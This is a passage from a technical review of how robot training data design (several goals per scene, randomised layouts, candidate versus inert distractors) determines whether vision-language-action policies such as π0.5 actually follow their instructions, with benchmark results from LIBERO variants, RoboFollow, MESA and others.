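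Ji and colleagues come closer to an experiment on the data itself. They tested OpenWAM, a world action model, which predicts future video along with the robot's actions. It succeeded in 11.05% of trials on held-out RoboTwin-IF scenes. They then fine-tuned it on demonstrations from other scenes, grouped so that the first images were identical but the instructions and movements differed. In one pair, one instruction was to get a white shoe and the other a brown shoe. After fine-tuning, success on the held-out scenes rose to 47.76%.

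Some of this gain may have come from practice with the simulator's objects and grasps. Fine-tuning a control model on the same number of recordings, but with one goal per scene, would show how much. The final score also doesn't prove that the model uses its goal input, because in a scene with two goals, a skilled policy that always carried out the same one would succeed half the time.

Ji and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity to tell the requested object from the others. The classifiers' average accuracy rose from 51.5%, close to chance, to 77.5% after the paired training, which suggests that the paired goals did matter.

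A separate experiment used 50 scenes with two feasible goals each but trained models on demonstrations of only one goal per scene. OpenWAM succeeded in 99.0% of trials with the demonstrated goal and 7.6% with the other. Two other models scored 9.0% and 9.6% on the goals without demonstrations. Training on one goal per scene evidently taught the models to move well but not to follow instructions. The dataset must contain demonstrations of the second goal, because making it feasible isn't enough.

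A network may still fail to distinguish between goals when several are feasible in the same scene. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a real-robot experiment in which six tasks shared one starting arrangement of four objects. A small VLA called VLA-Adapter, whose vision-language model stayed frozen during training, made the same movement whatever the instruction and never succeeded. With an added method for connecting the instruction to the action, it succeeded in 50% of trials. Placing several goals in one scene penalizes a network for ignoring the goal, but the network still needs a usable way to connect the instruction to the action.

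### LangGap

Hou and Zhao's benchmark shows that a policy may learn little about the other goals in its training scenes. The benchmark adds 59 new tasks to 40 original LIBERO tasks without moving any object. The original tasks use 30 distinct scenes, so a goal-blind policy could succeed on 75% of them. Because the full set of 99 tasks uses the same 30 scenes, that policy could succeed on only about 30% of the full set.

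A version of π0.5 trained on the original tasks succeeded in 93.8% of trials on those tasks and 21.4% of trials on the added ones, with 20 trials per task.

| What the new instruction changes | Added tasks | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Object to pick up | 38 | 29.3% |
| Destination | 13 | 0% |
| Description that picks out one of two bowls | 5 | 11.0% |
| Drawer action in place of moving the bowl | 3 | 31.7% |

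The zero comes from 260 trials, so a small sample doesn't explain it. Twelve of the 13 destination tasks take place in LIBERO-Spatial scenes, where every training demonstration ends with the bowl on the plate. π0.5 does follow destination words on LIBERO-Goal, where the training data contains several destinations, so Hou and Zhao's conclusion that it almost completely ignores such words is too general.

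The results for object changes vary more, from 0% to 80% across tasks. Hou and Zhao suggest that the policy succeeds when a new instruction happens to resemble one from training.

#### Adding the missing demonstrations

They next recorded about 150 scripted demonstrations for each of 16 added tasks and fine-tuned π0.5 in five ways. The table shows each run's success on the added tasks it included.

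| Tasks in training | Demonstrations | Test trials | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 added | 56 | 10 | 3.75% | 90% |
| 5 added, 1 original | 300 | 50 | 0% | 28% |
| 5 added, 40 original | about 2,000 | 50 | 0% | 4% |
| 16 added | about 2,400 | 80 | 26.2% | 6.2% |
| 16 added, 40 original | 4,093 | 80 | 26.2% | 27.5% |

Success fell from 90% with one added task to 28% with five and 6.2% with 16. This decline isn't enough to support Hou and Zhao's broad conclusion that shared-scene data has limited effect as tasks accumulate, and that better architectures and training strategies are needed alongside more varied data.

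The 90% success rate comes from nine successes in ten trials, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 60 to 98%. More importantly, as Hou and Zhao acknowledge, a policy trained on one task can succeed by always performing it. The result therefore tests whether the robot can learn the movement. The 28% success rate comes from 14 successes in 50 trials, and if the five tasks shared one scene, a policy that ignored its goal could succeed 20% of the time.

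When Hou and Zhao mixed in the 40 original tasks, success on the five added tasks fell from 28% to 4%, which they call dilution. The number of trials alone can't explain so large a drop, but the mixing also changed how often training used the added tasks. Both runs lasted 200,000 steps, and if every task contributed equally, the added tasks' share of the examples fell from about 83% to about 11%. Different sampling weights might have prevented much of the decline.

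The strangest result came from the run with 16 added tasks, which scored 6.2% on tasks it had trained on, with about 150 demonstrations each. Those tasks come from three suites with different scenes, so even a policy that ignored its goal could have succeeded on at least three of the 16, or 19%. Failure to follow instructions can't explain a score below that, so something else must have gone wrong. The problem was perhaps in the scripted demonstrations or in the fine-tuning, which updated a small set of added weights on a single graphics card, eight examples at a time.

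Other results also show that policies can learn many goals in one scene. Ordinary VLAs reach about 97% on the ten tasks of LIBERO-Goal with 50 demonstrations each, and Octo learned most of Ren and colleagues' nine tasks. Hou and Zhao's training runs suggest that a few added tasks can get lost in a large mixture.

### Shortcuts that remain in a shared scene

When tasks have identical starting states, a policy cannot work out from the first image which of them to perform. But the policy chooses actions throughout the episode, and later images contain more clues. Hou and Zhao's claim that such tasks end up "completely eliminating visual shortcuts" is therefore nearly right for the first image but too strong for the whole episode.

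Once the arm has moved toward the mug, the image shows where it is going. In RoboTwin-IF, a typical demonstration of lifting one object lasts eight seconds, or 200 images. Suppose two goals are equally likely and the arm's direction becomes obvious after one second. The first 25 images then leave 1 bit of uncertainty about the goal and the other 175 leave none, so the average over the recording is 0.125 bits. For seven-eighths of the training images, a policy can predict the next movement without its goal. It may learn to read the instruction at the start and then finish whatever the arm appears to be doing. Such a policy will tend to continue even if its first movement is wrong.

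In tasks with several steps, the policy may need the instruction again after the first step, depending on how the builder combines objects and destinations. In Ren and colleagues' grid, the robot has nine possible tasks at the start, or 3.17 bits of uncertainty. After it picks up the red apple, three containers remain possible, so the policy still needs 1.58 bits from the instruction. If each apple and the watermelon had only one possible container, three tasks would still share the opening scene, but the policy could infer the destination from the object in the gripper and ignore the second half of every instruction.

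The order of steps can also reveal the goal. Ji and colleagues recorded a real robot placing toy vegetables in slots in fixed orders, so the pieces left on the table showed which one came next. When they asked for a randomly chosen piece, two models trained on these recordings never succeeded in ten trials each, and a third succeeded twice. Several feasible goals were in view at every step, but the demonstrations paired each view with only one of them.

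A policy can use the goal input and still learn little about what the instruction means. It needs only enough of the wording to tell its training tasks apart, and if the objects stay in place, it can simply match each instruction to a location. In Hou and Zhao's test, π0.5 succeeded in 97.0% of trials on the ten original LIBERO-Goal tasks and 30.0% on nine new tasks in the same scene. Training with ten goals had taught it to distinguish those ten instructions but had taught it much less about how to recombine their parts.

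### The cost of more goals

Every added goal needs its own demonstrations. HapTile contains 1,726 demonstrations averaging about 26 seconds each, for a total of 750 minutes of recorded interaction, and operators also have to restore the scene between recordings. For a fixed number of demonstrations, more goals per scene means fewer scenes or fewer examples of each goal.

The first few added goals lower the goal-blind ceiling the most. A second goal reduces it from 100% to 50% and a third to 33%, while a tenth reduces it only from 11% to 10%. If the aim is just to penalize ignoring the goal, putting two goals in each of many scenes is a better use of effort than putting ten in each of a few. A good small design has two objects that can each go to two destinations, which gives four tasks and a ceiling of 25%. It leaves 2 bits of uncertainty about the task at the start and 1 bit after the grasp.

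Simulation makes the extra demonstrations easier to collect. Ji and colleagues used a scripted robot to produce 203,148 demonstrations, about 469 hours of recordings. Hou and Zhao could add tasks to LIBERO because its software can reload the original starting states exactly.

Researchers can't add a second goal to each scene in most published recordings of real robots. One such collection, DROID, contains 76,000 recordings from 564 scenes and 18 laboratories, according to Alian and colleagues. Adding the goals would require the same rooms, objects, cameras and robots, with everything back in its original position. Ji and colleagues note that having the recordings doesn't give a researcher access to the environments. Their auxiliary loss avoids the problem by pairing the recorded images with new instructions and outlines of the named targets, so it needs no new demonstrations.

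## Varying where objects and goals are placed

With several goals in one scene, a policy needs the instruction, but if the objects never move, it can still use location lookup by memorising one place for each instruction. Adding more goals only gives it more places to memorise. Lookup fails in training only if the same instruction leads to different places in different recordings.

### Three objects in three places

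Suppose an instruction tells a robot to pick up a mug, a bowl or a can. In dataset A, the mug is always on the left, the bowl in the middle and the can on the right. Dataset B uses all six arrangements equally often. In both datasets, each arrangement has the same number of demonstrations for each object. The table shows how often four kinds of policy could pick the right object on their own training data.

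| Policy | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the same place | 33% | 33% |
| Goes to one fixed place for each instruction | 100% | 33% |
| Recognises the whole arrangement and recalls where the named object stood in it | 100% | 100% |
| Finds the named object in the image | 100% | 100% |

In both datasets, once the policy has seen the scene, the goal adds log₂ 3 (about 1.58) bits of information about where to reach. If the policy has read the instruction first, the image adds nothing in A and 1.58 bits in B.

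Dataset B rules out simple lookup, but a policy could still memorise all 18 combinations of arrangement and instruction. A network with billions of weights could do that easily, and it would fail only in arrangements missing from training. A builder therefore needs many arrangements and should keep some out of training for testing.

The objects also have to move independently. If the builder only shifted all three objects by one place at a time, with the last one wrapping around to the front, the bowl would always follow the mug. A policy could then reach the bowl by looking for the mug.

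### Swapping objects after training

Guo and colleagues trained nine policies on RoboFollow, which has high scene entropy, and then swapped objects while keeping the instructions the same. In the spatial-relations scene, instructions pick out one of several similar objects with phrases such as "to the left of". Swapping objects in this scene lowered π0's intent score, which measures whether a policy attempts the right thing, from 98.2% to 0.0%, and π0.5's from 99.1% to 45.5%. Five other policies also fell to zero, four of them from above 70%.

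π0.5 rarely succeeded in the trained layout without an instruction, so it did use the instruction when given one. After the swap, the policies presumably went to the same places they had gone for those instructions in training.

The swap hurt performance much less in a scene where instructions name colours, sizes and shapes, with π0 falling from 95.6% to 77.5%. Moving a block doesn't change these properties, but it can change which block is on the left, so the policy has to work that out again.

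*LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a modified version of LIBERO, includes a similar swap. It reports that policies scoring above 90% on standard LIBERO can drop to 0.0% under its changes. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) reproduces the LIBERO-PRO leaderboard, on which OpenVLA and π0 score 0% in all four suites after a swap, while π0.5 scores between 8% and 38%.

Policies probably go to the wrong place less often than these success rates suggest. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, recorded where the gripper first closed. On the swapped Goal suite, π0.5 went to the right object in 75.8% of trials but completed the task in only 33.2%. None of the policies they tested ever succeeded on six of the 20 swapped Goal and Spatial tasks. In five of those six, however, π0.5 reached the right object in at least 60% of trials, so something other than finding the object must have made them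 hard.

Scores from another *LIBERO-PRO* test, which changes the task, need even more care. Singh and Kanjilal point out that the usual software takes the instruction from a file name that the test leaves unchanged, so a policy may fail because it is given the old instruction but scored on the new goal. They cite an independent rerun in which giving π0.5 the correct instruction raised its average from 4% to 26%. The swap test doesn't have this problem because it keeps the original instruction.

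### Remedies that keep the layout fixed

Guo and colleagues tried several ways to close the gap without adding training layouts. They tested these only in the scene with colours, sizes and shapes, where 16 tasks share a layout. Their results therefore don't cover the spatial-relations scene, where the collapse was worst.

More data of the same kind helped a little. Doubling the demonstrations from 25 to 50 per task raised π0.5's intent score after a swap from 69.8% to 75.7%. Using five wordings of each instruction instead of one raised it from 72.8% to 79.0%. Training for 6,000 steps instead of 2,000 raised the score in the trained layout from 86.4% to 93.6% but lowered the score after a swap from 79.2% to 75.7%. This drop is small, but it would be expected if longer training strengthened memorised locations.

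The next table shows what happened when they changed the model or the training method. All figures are intent scores in per cent.

| Policy | Trained layout | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 93.6 | 75.7 |
| π0.5 with classifier-free guidance, scale 1.2 | 55.9 | 50.4 |
| π0.5 with classifier-free guidance, scale 1.5 | 43.6 | 37.8 |
| Qwen3-VL with an action network | 67.9 | 6.3 |
| The same, also trained on visual questions (three versions) | 60.1 to 68.2 | 0.0 to 3.5 |
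| LangForce | 65.1 | 6.3 |

Before any robot training, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL answered 19 of 20 questions about the scene correctly, while the one inside the fine-tuned π0.5 got three right. Yet the policy built on Qwen3-VL did much worse after a swap. The backbone wasn't the only difference between the two policies, since π0.5 had already trained on a large amount of other robot data. Still, the result shows that a policy can fail to use what its backbone knew about a scene. Mixing visual questions into the robot training, which should help a network keep such knowledge, didn't improve the result.

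LangForce, the training method of Lian and colleagues, strengthens the link between instructions and actions, but Guo and colleagues argue that it doesn't teach what the instructions mean. A simpler reason to expect little from LangForce here is that a policy that uses location lookup already depends completely on its instruction. Classifier-free guidance, which computes a movement with and without the instruction and exaggerates the difference, hurt π0.5's performance even in the trained layout.

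These results do not show that better data would fail. Guo and colleagues say they did not test more varied training layouts and suggest doing so next. This would require new training layouts, because the swapped layouts would no longer be a valid test if the agent had trained on them.

### Separating lookup from habit

If a robot returns to an object's old location after a swap, it may be ignoring the instruction and repeating what it always did in that scene, or it may be using the instruction to recall where the named object used to stand. Zhang and colleagues distinguished these explanations by keeping the scene unchanged and naming a different object.

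They chose five combinations of scene and instruction from LIBERO-Object in which three places differ. A policy that ignores the instruction should go to the scene's original target. A policy that uses lookup should go to where the newly named object stood when it was the target in training. The third place is where that object stands now. The table counts trials by where the gripper first closed.

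| Policy | Trials | Original target's place | Named object's training place | Named object itself | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

π0-FAST is a version of π0 that outputs its movements as tokens. It and the other two π models mostly used lookup, while OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA mostly ignored the new instruction. Almost no trial ended at the object that the instruction named.

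This result also makes some earlier goal-swap tests harder to interpret. Jiang and colleagues found that π0.5 usually approached the old target on LIBERO-Object when the instruction named a new one. The policy may have ignored the instruction, but in some trials it may instead have looked up where the newly named object stood in training. Every target in that suite has one of only two training places, so the old target may have been standing in that same place.

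#### Two routes from the instruction to the arm

Zhang and colleagues then studied how the instruction affects movement in π0.5, which represents image patches, words and planned movements as tokens. A mechanism called attention passes information between tokens. Information from the instruction can reach the movement tokens directly or through the image tokens. They blocked each route in turn and ran 200 trials with swapped objects.

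π0.5 reached the moved object in 29 trials with both routes open, in 64 with the direct route blocked, and in none with the image route blocked. Blocking the direct route also reduced the number of trials that ended at the object's old location from 119 to 61. So π0.5 could find some moved objects by sight, but information from the direct route often led the arm to the old location.

In the original layouts, π0.5 usually reached the right object with either route blocked. In a larger run of 250 trials, it did so 249 times with the direct route blocked and 213 times with the image route blocked. Both routes direct the model to the same place when nothing has moved, so training in those layouts does little to favor the one that uses sight.

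π0 behaved differently. Blocking either route didn't lead it to the moved object in any of the 200 trials, by the same strict count, which leaves out cases where the object had landed on another task's training place. Attention from the object's name to the object in the image was also weak in π0 and strong in π0.5, and this difference was already present before the models trained on LIBERO. The same failure can therefore come from a network that can't find the object or from one that can but doesn't act on it.

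Zhang and colleagues' correction strengthens the image route and removes the direct route while the robot runs. It raised π0.5's success on the swapped Object suite from 16.6% to 40.8% without retraining. Zhang and colleagues also tested a form of guidance from Fang and colleagues that amplifies the effect of the whole instruction. When the target was the alphabet soup, this guidance reduced correct reaches from 21 to 5 out of 50, and most of the other reaches ended at the butter, which was now in the soup's old place. Amplifying an instruction can therefore strengthen lookup, which may partly explain why this guidance also failed on RoboFollow.

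### Randomising the layout

To rule out lookup, a dataset builder should choose the parts of each recording independently. The builder first picks the objects, then gives each one a position that doesn't depend on what it is, and does the same for destinations such as plates and stoves. The builder picks the goal last, so that a policy can't infer it from the layout. Destinations have to vary because if the plate never moved, a policy could find the mug by sight and still carry it to a memorised spot.

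Small shifts in an object's position don't force a policy to use its goal input, because it can go to a memorised location and correct its aim at the end. Singh and Kanjilal moved the target in LIBERO-Object by measured distances along two axes. π0.5 succeeded in over 90% of trials at 7 cm, about 60% at 14 cm, 7 to 11% at 28 cm and none at 35 cm. LIBERO's own starting regions for objects are well within the range that π0.5 can correct.

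Recording every new layout by hand would be expensive, but in simulation a program can adapt old demonstrations. Singh and Kanjilal split each recording into phases, such as approaching the mug or placing it on the plate, and link each phase to one object. If the object moves and turns, the gripper's path moves and turns with it:

$$\tilde{T}_{e} = \tilde{T}_{o}\,T_{o}^{-1}\,T_{e}$$

Here T_e is the gripper's recorded position and orientation, T_o is the object's, and a tilde marks the new version of each. The program joins the phases with new movements, replays the result in the simulator and keeps it only if the task succeeds.

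About 70% of attempts placed objects and fixtures almost anywhere the robot could use, and the rest used smaller shifts. Attempts with spatial instructions, such as "the bowl next to the plate", used only smaller shifts, because the instruction has to remain true. Such instructions therefore limit how freely a builder can randomise a scene. The final training set had 132,610 recordings.

RageVLA, the policy trained on this data, has 0.21 billion parameters, compared with 3.3 billion for π0.5. It succeeded in 96.5% of trials on the swapped Object suite, while π0.5, trained on the original layouts, succeeded in 19.5%. On the swapped Goal suite it did no better than π0.5 (36% against 38%), although on some of those tasks every policy seems to fail.

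The data alone may not explain the gain on Object. RageVLA also receives a list of detected objects and their positions, and Singh and Kanjilal did not test the effects of the data and the list separately. When they withheld the list at test time, RageVLA still succeeded in 69% of trials in swapped layouts, so it could locate many objects from its camera inputs. This suggests that the varied data helped on its own, but confirming this would require training another policy on the same data without the list.

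Singh and Kanjilal also tested whether RageVLA was replaying memorised paths by giving it the wrong object positions while leaving the camera images unchanged. Its success in the original layouts, where memorised paths would have worked, fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, which shows that it wasn't replaying them.

RageVLA's training randomised positions but not colours or textures. When *LIBERO-PRO* changed the objects' appearance in the Long suite, RageVLA scored 45% and π0.5 scored 92%. Randomising positions evidently doesn't make a policy robust to changes in features that stayed fixed in training.

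### A new layout for every demonstration

Wilcox, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *MESA*, used a different layout and a different set of other objects in every demonstration. Their simulated dataset for a one-armed robot has 70 tasks with 100 demonstrations each. Every scene contains several possible pairs of object and destination.

For ten tasks, the target object always started on one half of the table in training and on the other half in the test. π0.5 averaged 73.0% with targets in the familiar half and 68.6% with targets in the new half, where it should have done badly if it had relied on memorised places. π0 fell further, from 64.6% to 42.2%, though it did worse still on LIBERO's swapped Object suite, where Zhang and colleagues found that it never reached the moved object.

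This is probably the best evidence that varied layouts reduce location lookup, because the same models did far worse on the swapped Object suite after training on LIBERO's fixed layouts. But the two tests differ in other ways. A swap puts another object in the target's old place, which may make a policy more likely to reach there than an empty spot would, and the benchmarks have different tasks and amounts of data.

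Wilcox and colleagues also measured whether policies followed the instruction. Their language-following rate is

$$L = \frac{S}{S+D}$$

where S is the share of trials in which the policy completes the requested task and D is the share in which it completes a different one. For π0.5 the rate was 87.6% in ordinary tests and 84.5% with targets in the new half of the table. Its ordinary success rate was 62.8%, so it completed the wrong task in only about 9% of trials. Most of its failures were trials in which it completed nothing, and the rate leaves those out.

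Replacing each instruction with a random one from the benchmark substantially reduced π0.5's success. This confirms that the policy couldn't infer the task from the scene. It doesn't rule out lookup, because a policy that uses lookup would also fail with the wrong instruction. Only the test with the two halves of the table provides evidence about lookup.

#### What varied layouts cost

Policies that can't rely on lookup have to solve a harder problem, and some networks fail at it. Wilcox and colleagues trained a version of Diffusion Policy that reached 90.7% on a large set of LIBERO tasks but averaged 1.1% on their benchmark. When they trained it on a single task, putting a lime in a bowl, it did reasonably well with 1,000 demonstrations and much worse with 100. π0.5 did better with ten demonstrations per task than π0 did with 100, so good pretraining can make up for having far fewer demonstrations.

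Adding more tasks doesn't replace better pretraining. Wilcox and colleagues added ten demonstrations of each of 736 extra tasks and kept the number of training steps the same. With targets in the new half of the table, π0 improved from 42.2% to 54.4%, but π0.5 hardly changed. Neither model improved consistently on the other tests.

Automatic generation can also bias the layouts. If a program discards the scenes it can't solve, easy positions become more common. Wilcox and colleagues checked for this and found that the frequency of starting positions in any part of the table differed from an unbiased distribution by at most about 15%.

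It is still unclear how many layouts are enough. Neither Wilcox and colleagues nor Singh and Kanjilal varied the number of layouts while keeping the number of demonstrations fixed. A useful experiment would give each task 50 demonstrations spread over one, five, 25 or 50 layouts, and test every policy in the same unseen layouts.

### Evidence from broader data

RoboFollow found poor instruction following, but it tested policies fine-tuned in a handful of scenes. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) reports much better instruction following from a model with about 5 billion parameters, trained on far broader data. The data included recordings from many robots and homes, some of them of failed attempts, and videos of people doing tasks.

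π0.7 was tested on sequences of three to six instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from its training data. It did significantly better than π0.5 and its successor, π0.6. A policy can't have memorised where things are in a room it has never seen, so locations memorised during training are of little use there.

Ai and colleagues also tested instructions that reversed the training data. In the recordings, the robot always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, so they told it to put the dishes in the bin and the rubbish in the tub. They also told it to move food from the microwave to the fridge, although they had collected data only for moving it from the fridge to the microwave. π0.7 again did significantly better than the earlier models, even though repeating the behaviour in the training data would have meant doing the wrong task.

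These results are strong evidence that such policies can learn to follow instructions, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from varied layouts. π0.7 also has a new architecture and receives more detailed prompts, which can include notes on the speed and quality of a recording and images of what the scene should look like a few seconds later. Ai and colleagues report that more diverse data improved performance when training included these detailed prompts, so the two may work best together.

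## Adding distractor objects

Varied layouts force a policy to locate its target, but if a mug is the only object on the table worth picking up, the policy can find it without an instruction. Adding other objects can help, depending on how they are used in the demonstrations.

An inert distractor is an extra object that is never the target in a given scene during training, whereas a candidate distractor is an extra object that is the target in other training episodes of the same scene. The two can look the same in a photograph of the table because they differ in whether any demonstration in that scene targets them.

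### What each kind adds

Suppose a scene holds n objects, and m of them are the target equally often. For a policy that has seen the scene, the uncertainty about the goal is

$$H(g\mid o) = \log_2 m$$

The total number of objects, n, doesn't appear in the formula.

| Objects on the table | Targets in training | Goal entropy given the scene | Highest goal-blind score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | Mug | 0 bits | 100% |
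| Mug and nine others | Mug | 0 bits | 100% |
| Mug and bowl | Both | 1 bit | 50% |
| Mug, bowl and eight others | Mug and bowl | 1 bit | 50% |
| Ten objects | All ten | 3.32 bits | 10% |

Adding nine distractors that are never the goal makes a mug harder to spot, but a policy can still learn to go to the mug whatever the instruction. That strategy fails half the time if the scene instead has one distractor that is the goal as often as the mug is.

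Inert distractors can even make a dataset worse. Suppose a mug and a bowl are each the target in half the recordings of a scene, so the goal has 1 bit of entropy given the scene. If the operator adds a sponge whenever the target is the mug and a can whenever it is the bowl, the extra object reveals the goal and the entropy falls to zero. A builder should therefore choose distractors independently of the goal.

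Some simulators draw new objects for every demonstration, so no scene repeats. Whether a policy needs the instruction then depends on how the simulator picks the target. If it picks at random from the n objects on the table, the uncertainty about the target is log₂ n bits across all the scenes it could generate, and memorising individual scenes won't help with new ones. If it draws targets from one list and distractors from another, a policy can learn the lists and ignore the instruction.

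### The distractors in LIBERO-Object

Jiang and colleagues list the contents of all ten LIBERO-Object scenes. Each scene has six groceries, one of which is the target. Each of the suite's ten groceries is the target in one scene and a distractor in five others. All the distractors are inert, because no grocery is ever the target in a scene where it is a distractor.

The lists follow the order of ten groceries in a ring: alphabet soup, cream cheese, milk, tomato sauce, butter, orange juice, chocolate pudding, barbecue sauce, ketchup, salad dressing, and back to the soup. Each scene contains six consecutive groceries from the ring, and the second is the target. If a policy detects only the soup, there are still six possible targets, or 2.58 bits of uncertainty. If it also detects the salad dressing and the butter, only one scene fits, and the target there is the soup.

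The distractors thus help identify the target, which is why Lian and colleagues' goal-blind policy could score 99.6% with five other groceries in view. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) provides weaker evidence from DeepThinkVLA, a policy that writes out its reasoning before it moves. Swapping the object names in that reasoning, but not in the instruction, lowered success by 19.3 percentage points on LIBERO-Goal but only 3.2 on LIBERO-Object.

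The distractors' positions matter too. The suite has two target places, and in each scene the target occupies one and a distractor occupies the other. In *ManipScope*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) named each distractor in turn and recorded which object the robot moved first. π0.5 moved the named distractor first in 99 of 100 runs when it stood in the other target place, but in only 49 of 400 runs when it was one of the four distractors elsewhere. A second policy, StarVLA, did so in 100 of 100 and 0 of 400 runs, respectively.

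π0.5 moved the right object in about 30% of these runs, mostly when that object stood where targets had stood in training. This fits the location lookup that Zhang and colleagues found. Jiang and colleagues measured only 13.0% in a similar test, and the reason for the gap isn't clear.

Recording all six groceries as targets in every scene would turn the distractors into candidates. The suite would then have 60 tasks, 2.58 bits of goal entropy and a goal-blind ceiling of 17%. At 50 demonstrations per task, this would take 3,000 demonstrations instead of 500. Spreading the original 500 across the 60 tasks would leave about eight for each. The builder would also have to shuffle the groceries' positions to rule out lookup.

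### Asking for an inert distractor

Fang and colleagues' LIBERO-CF benchmark shows what happens when someone asks for an object that was inert in training. It has four suites:

- **CF-Spatial** has 15 tasks whose targets were background objects in the original scenes.
- **CF-Object** has ten tasks that name a different object from the trained one.
- **CF-Long** has ten tasks with several steps and new targets.
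- **CF-OOD** has 15 tasks with objects that were absent from the fine-tuning data.

Each task has 50 trials and two scores. The faithful score is the percentage of trials in which the policy follows the instruction, and the biased score is the percentage in which it does the scene's original task. The table shows both scores for touching the object, with the faithful score first.

| Suite | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0.5 |
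|---|---|---|---|
| CF-Spatial | 6.8 / 84.7 | 70.9 / 37.1 | 39.3 / 61.3 |
| CF-Object | 2.0 / 99.6 | 6.0 / 59.4 | 11.4 / 68.8 |
| CF-Long | 4.0 / 62.9 | 20.4 / 83.1 | 51.6 / 58.4 |
| CF-OOD | 6.0 / 87.3 | 18.0 / 72.4 | 20.7 / 74.0 |
| Average | 4.7 / 83.6 | 28.8 / 63.0 | 30.8 / 65.6 |

The policies also completed the old task much more often than the new one. π0.5 completed the old task in 60.9% of trials and the new one in 13.2%.

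Every policy has its lowest faithful score on CF-Object, even lower than on the suite with unfamiliar objects. Unfamiliarity probably doesn't explain this, because each grocery in LIBERO-Object is the target in some training scene. But the policies had rarely or never practised grasping these objects in their new places, which may explain some of the failures to complete the task.

#### Removing the old target

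When Fang and colleagues removed the old target from the CF-Spatial scenes, all three policies improved, but by different amounts.

| Policy | Touched the named object: before, after | Completed the task: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6.8%, 31.9% | 1.1%, 14.4% |
| π0 | 70.9%, 92.7% | 34.4%, 51.1% |
| π0.5 | 39.3%, 68.5% | 24.4%, 54.4% |
| Average | 39.0%, 64.4% | 20.0%, 40.0% |

Removing the old target doubled success, even though it made the scene less like the training data. The policies could therefore already reach and handle many of the inert distractors, but the arm had been going to the old target instead.

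Some of the gain may come from having fewer objects to choose from. Removing an inert distractor instead of the usual target would test this. Habit also can't explain every failure, since OpenVLA-OFT still missed the named object in about two-thirds of trials after its usual target was removed.

Fang and colleagues' guidance amplifies the instruction's effect. With the old targets in place, the stronger version of this guidance raised π0.5's average faithful contact score to 46.3%.

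#### Adding one or two demonstrations

Another remedy is to make the unused distractors possible targets. Fang and colleagues tried this on a real robot. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of one task, plus zero, one or two demonstrations of each of two other tasks in the same scene.

In one scene, the robot had practised picking up the middle of three identical cups. With no extra demonstrations, it failed in all 20 trials of picking up the left or right cup. It succeeded four times with one extra demonstration of each task and six times with two. In another scene, the neglected tasks used the same cup but different destinations, and successes rose from three of 20 with no extra demonstrations to four with one and 16 with two.

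These small additions raise the goal entropy in each scene from 0 to 0.53 and then 0.82 bits. They also show the robot movements it had not practised, so the gains don't come only from a more informative goal. Where the movements were nearly identical, a single demonstration helped a lot. After practising 20 times with a can of Coke and once each with Sprite and Fanta, the robot went for the right can in 19 of 20 trials with Sprite and Fanta.

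### Distractors that resemble the target

Even when the distractors could themselves be targets, a policy may need only one word of the instruction. If a table holds a red mug and a blue bowl, either "red" or "mug" is enough to identify the mug. Adding a red bowl and a blue mug makes both words necessary. With four equally likely targets, the instruction provides 2 bits, one from the colour and one from the object type. A policy that uses only the colour will pick the right object half the time.

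*InstructMove* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) has four tasks in simulated scenes, with distractors that resemble the target in various ways. In one task, the target has five distractors from other categories. In another, it has two distractors from its own category that differ in colour, size, shape or material, so a category name such as "mug" doesn't identify the target, but adding an adjective may be enough. A third task has two objects of the same kind, and the instruction identifies one by its position relative to a reference object. In the last task, both the object and its destination are ambiguous.

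After training with 100 demonstrations per task, π0.5 reached the right object in 82% of trials in the category task and 81% in the attribute task, compared with 17% and 33% for choosing at random. In the spatial task, four policies scored between 36% and 51%. Choosing at random between the two matching objects would give 50%, so these scores provide no evidence that the policies used the spatial phrase.

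Zhao and colleagues also examined 18 trials of the category task in which π0.5 failed to reach the target. In 15 of them, the robot lifted a distractor that shared a feature with the target, such as a yellow lotion bottle instead of a "yellow lemon". They interpret this as a failure to combine the parts of the description. This is plausible, but the shared features included shape and how an object can be used, which many household objects have in common. Comparing these distractors with the ones the robot left alone would strengthen the evidence.

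#### Alternative, generic, empty and absent targets

Zhao and colleagues tested whether π0.5 depended on the instruction by giving it five kinds of instruction in the same 100 scenes. The objects were new examples of familiar categories.

| Instruction | What counts | Reached | Lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the original target | That target | 74% | 48% |
| Names another visible object | The newly named object | 72% | 53% |
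| Says only "object" | Any object | 100% | 66% |
| Empty | Any object | 100% | 64% |
| Names an absent object | Any object | 99% | 66% |

The policy found the alternative target about as often as the original, whereas π0.5 touched the new target in only 11.4% of trials on CF-Object. The distractors may explain much of this difference, but InstructMove also varies its layouts and objects, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the distractors.

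When the instruction named no valid target, the robot nearly always reached for something. The lifting rates in the last three rows aren't directly comparable with those in the first two, because trials in the last three always ran to the time limit. Still, the instruction seems to influence which object the robot picks up, but not whether it picks one up. The dataset kept only demonstrations that completed their task, so the robot had little reason to learn to hold still. To train a robot to decline impossible requests, a builder would need to include examples of refusals.

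### Adding distractors by editing images

Arranging clutter by hand is slow. In 2023, two systems, GenAug and ROSIE, used image generators to add objects to existing robot recordings or change the background, while keeping the recorded movements. The ROSIE paper reported that policies trained on the edited images coped better with unfamiliar distractors.

Painting distractors into a scene can teach a policy to find a mug among other objects. But the recorded arm never reaches for the distractors, so the policy doesn't have to use the word "mug" to choose its target. ROSIE could also replace the target and change the instruction to match. This exposes a policy to more objects and names, but the policy may still be able to infer the goal from each edited scene alone.

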